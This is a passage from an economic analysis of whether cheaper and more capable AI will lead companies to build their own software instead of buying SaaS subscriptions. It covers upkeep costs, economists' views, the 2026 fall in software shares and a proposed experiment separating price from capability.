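| Upkeep halves | $65,000 | $23,500 | 2.8 |

A 13-fold fall in the price of AI shortens the wait by less than a year. An AI model that could do half of the employee's upkeep work would shorten it by about three years, if the model cost little to run.

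AI bills may not fall either. Drawing on McKinsey's research, Gross (2026) reports in *Enterprises keep betting on coding agents despite lackluster results* that coding agents use more computing power than earlier tools, and that most businesses are overrunning their AI budgets as programmers rely more on these agents. In EY's survey, most senior leaders were reconsidering their approach because of token costs.

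Kahn (2026), in *Wall Street is convinced AI will kill SaaS*, asked economists and historians whether customers would stop buying software. SaaS, or software as a service, is software that vendors run online and sell by subscription. Kahn starts from the British economist Ronald Coase's argument that a company's choice to buy or make something depends largely on how easily it can write and enforce a contract for it. Accounting software is fairly standard, so a contract is easy to write and companies tend to buy it. They are more likely to build a tool that only they need or whose requirements keep changing.

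Lorenz Ekerdt, an economist at Stony Brook University, told Kahn that companies have become more specialized over most of the past century. He expects more niche software, but from existing vendors, which already have procedures for security and code review. James Cortada, a historian of information technology, thinks using AI to replace something like a payroll system is too risky. He also expects any change to be slow. Businesses took most of a decade to move to the cloud, and even then many kept their most vital data on servers they controlled.

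Oliver Hart, a Nobel Prize-winning economist at Harvard, was less sure whether companies would buy software or build their own. AI makes it cheaper for vendors to adapt their products to each customer, which is a reason to keep buying. But some vendors charge customers for moving their data elsewhere, and a customer may build its own software to avoid those fees. Hart added that a company might start building just to get better terms from its vendor.

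The strength of such a threat depends on how the cost of the in-house product compares with that of the subscription. In the example, the subscription costs $108,000 over three years and the in-house product costs $140,000, so the vendor can ignore the threat. If upkeep halves, the in-house product costs $102,500, and the vendor has to offer a discount of about 5% to match it. In-house software could thus lower prices even if few companies ever built it, and surveys of what companies build would not show the effect.

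Liability is harder to price. Westenberg argues that a hospital that buys a patient-records system also gets a company, with insurance and lawyers, that it can hold responsible when something goes wrong. A hospital that wrote its own system would bear that risk itself, however little the code cost.

Some vendors also own information that a competitor can't generate. Joel Hron, the chief technology officer of Thomson Reuters, made this argument about legal, tax and medical information in a commentary for Fortune (2026). He argued that an AI agent's legal research can only be as good as the material it draws on, so decades of edited content become more valuable as agents spread. Thomson Reuters sells such content. His argument doesn't apply to a vendor whose database contains only what its customers entered, because those customers can in principle take their records with them if they leave.

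AI could make it easier for customers to leave a software vendor. Converting records to another format is a translation job, and software can check the result, much as with GitHub's rewrite. Retraining employees and winning their trust would still take time. Vendors may also try to make leaving harder. PYMNTS reports that some now meter AI agents' access to their products, which brings in revenue but also gives customers the motive Hart described for building their own software.

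Kahn's main historical comparison is with desktop publishing, which led people in the 1980s to predict the end of commercial print shops. But the number of American print shops rose to a record 62,000 in 1995, because the technology also made them easier to open. Competition then cut their margins and eventually forced the industry to consolidate. If software follows this path, customers will keep buying it, but vendors will earn less from each sale. The precedent is evidence against mass replacement by in-house tools, but it supports TechSpot's broader claim that the market will change.

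*The SaaSpocalypse Is Coming... Or Is It?*, a reply to Kahn on the software vendor Pega's forum, agrees that companies will still need governance, legal compliance and business expertise, and concludes that platforms like Pega remain highly relevant. But customers who need all these things can still negotiate a lower price for them. Another commentary in Fortune (2026), published three weeks after Kahn's article, says that talk of a "SaaSpocalypse" may be exaggerated but that the forces behind it are real.

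### Software shares in 2026

Investors sharply lowered their valuations of software companies in early 2026. The figures in the table come from Wong's *What Wall Street Gets Wrong About SaaS* (2026), The Next Web (2026) and 钛媒体's *2026企业软件AI发展趋势报告* (2026).

| | Period | Change |
|---|---|---|
| IGV, an index of software shares | September 2025 to early February 2026 | −30% |
| Figma | August 2025 to February 2026 | −72% |
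| ServiceNow | August 2025 to February 2026 | −42% |
| Workday | August 2025 to February 2026 | −26% |
| 153 enterprise software companies, weighted equally | Start of 2026 to April 10 | −24% |
| Salesforce | Start of 2026 to about April 20 | About −30% |

The worst period followed February 2, when Anthropic announced an addition to its Claude Cowork product that could review contracts and draft nondisclosure agreements. Technology companies lost $285 billion of market value within 24 hours, according to Kahn. LegalZoom, which sells legal services online, lost nearly 20%. By late March, software shares had recovered some of the loss but were still about 8% below their end-of-January level.

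Commentators disagreed about why shares fell. INSEAD Knowledge's *Will AI Eat SaaS for Lunch?* connects a fall of nearly $1 trillion over several days in February to an article by Citrini Research, which argued that AI would displace the software industry. The Next Web emphasizes that customers need fewer licenses if one employee with AI can do the work of five. That could happen even if no customer wrote its own software, so the fall in shares isn't specific evidence that investors expected in-house software to replace vendors.

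Several analysts and executives thought investors had overreacted. Vivek Arya of Bank of America called the selling indiscriminate and logically inconsistent, and Mark Murphy of JPMorgan called it illogical to expect every company to write and maintain its own software. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued that agents would use existing software rather than replace it, though he would profit in either case because Nvidia sells the chips that agents run on.

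钛媒体, a Chinese technology publication, describes the year as a roller coaster in which panic came first and companies' results and order figures followed. Figma's shares, for example, fell 72% in about six months, but its revenue was still growing quickly the following summer. Share prices reflect expectations for many years ahead, so strong sales in 2026 don't prove investors wrong.

### Cheaper AI and better AI

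Investors were alarmed by a new product at a time when AI prices were not falling. The average price per token that businesses paid on Ramp's platform peaked in late February, weeks after Anthropic's announcement, and the large price cuts began in July. Investors may have expected those cuts, but the timing suggests they were reacting mainly to AI's new capabilities.

Programmers also rely heavily on the best models. On Ramp's platform, engineering accounts for most of the AI spending assigned to a department, and frontier models account for most of the spending on models. Gergely writes in *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* that Sumner rewrote Bun with Anthropic's Fable. Thomas used Anthropic's Opus 5.5 for his Adobe imitations and announced them no more than 16 days after the model's release.

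Epoch's 47% can help explain how a type of project spreads after a new model makes it possible, but not the first such project, because no earlier price exists for comparison. If the AI for GitHub's rewrite gets cheaper at Epoch's average rate, the $120,000 bill will be about $9,500 a year later. At 66% a quarter, the rate for newly reached performance, it would be about $1,600. A much smaller company could then afford the tokens, though it would still need people like Toub and colleagues to review the result. This projection is uncertain, because Gundlach and colleagues' programming data were also compatible with a price rise.

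Price and ability often change together when a new model comes out. With the mix of tokens used earlier to estimate a coding agent's costs, Opus 5.5 costs about 43% less than Opus 5, but it is also newer, so we can't tell from Thomas's project whether he needed a cheaper model or a better one. The fall in costs that Epoch measured probably explains more in customer support, where cheap models can handle many questions, although better answers matter there too.

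An experiment could separate the two effects. Researchers would choose 100 software products that companies now buy and have agents build a replacement for each. They would count a replacement as worthwhile if its full cost over three years, including checking, upkeep and switching, was less than the price of subscribing for the same period. The table shows possible results.

| | AI at last year's price | AI at this year's price |
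|---|---|---|
| Last year's best ability | 4 products | 7 products |
| This year's best ability | 20 products | 30 products |

The researchers would fill in the top right cell using the cheapest current model that is only as capable as last year's best model. For the bottom left cell, they would run this year's best model and multiply the AI bill by how many times cheaper last year's ability had become. In these invented results, lower prices alone would make three more products worth replacing, greater ability alone would add 16, and another seven would need both. Suppose one of those seven has a subscription that costs $50,000 over three years, and only this year's best model can build the replacement, for $5,000 in AI and $30,000 in other costs. The replacement is worthwhile at $35,000, but at 13 times the AI price it would cost $95,000.

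Running 100 such projects would be expensive, and the researchers would have to estimate three years of upkeep in advance. Existing usage data could give a rougher answer, because price and ability sometimes changed separately in 2026. On August 21, OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Sol without replacing the model. Less than two weeks later, it released GPT-6 Astra, which was better than Sol but cost about 60% more per task at the highest effort setting. If price matters most, companies should have started more software projects after the August cut, not counting work that moved to Sol from other models. A larger increase after Astra's release would suggest that ability matters more. Researchers could run the same comparison on customer support to see whether price matters more there.
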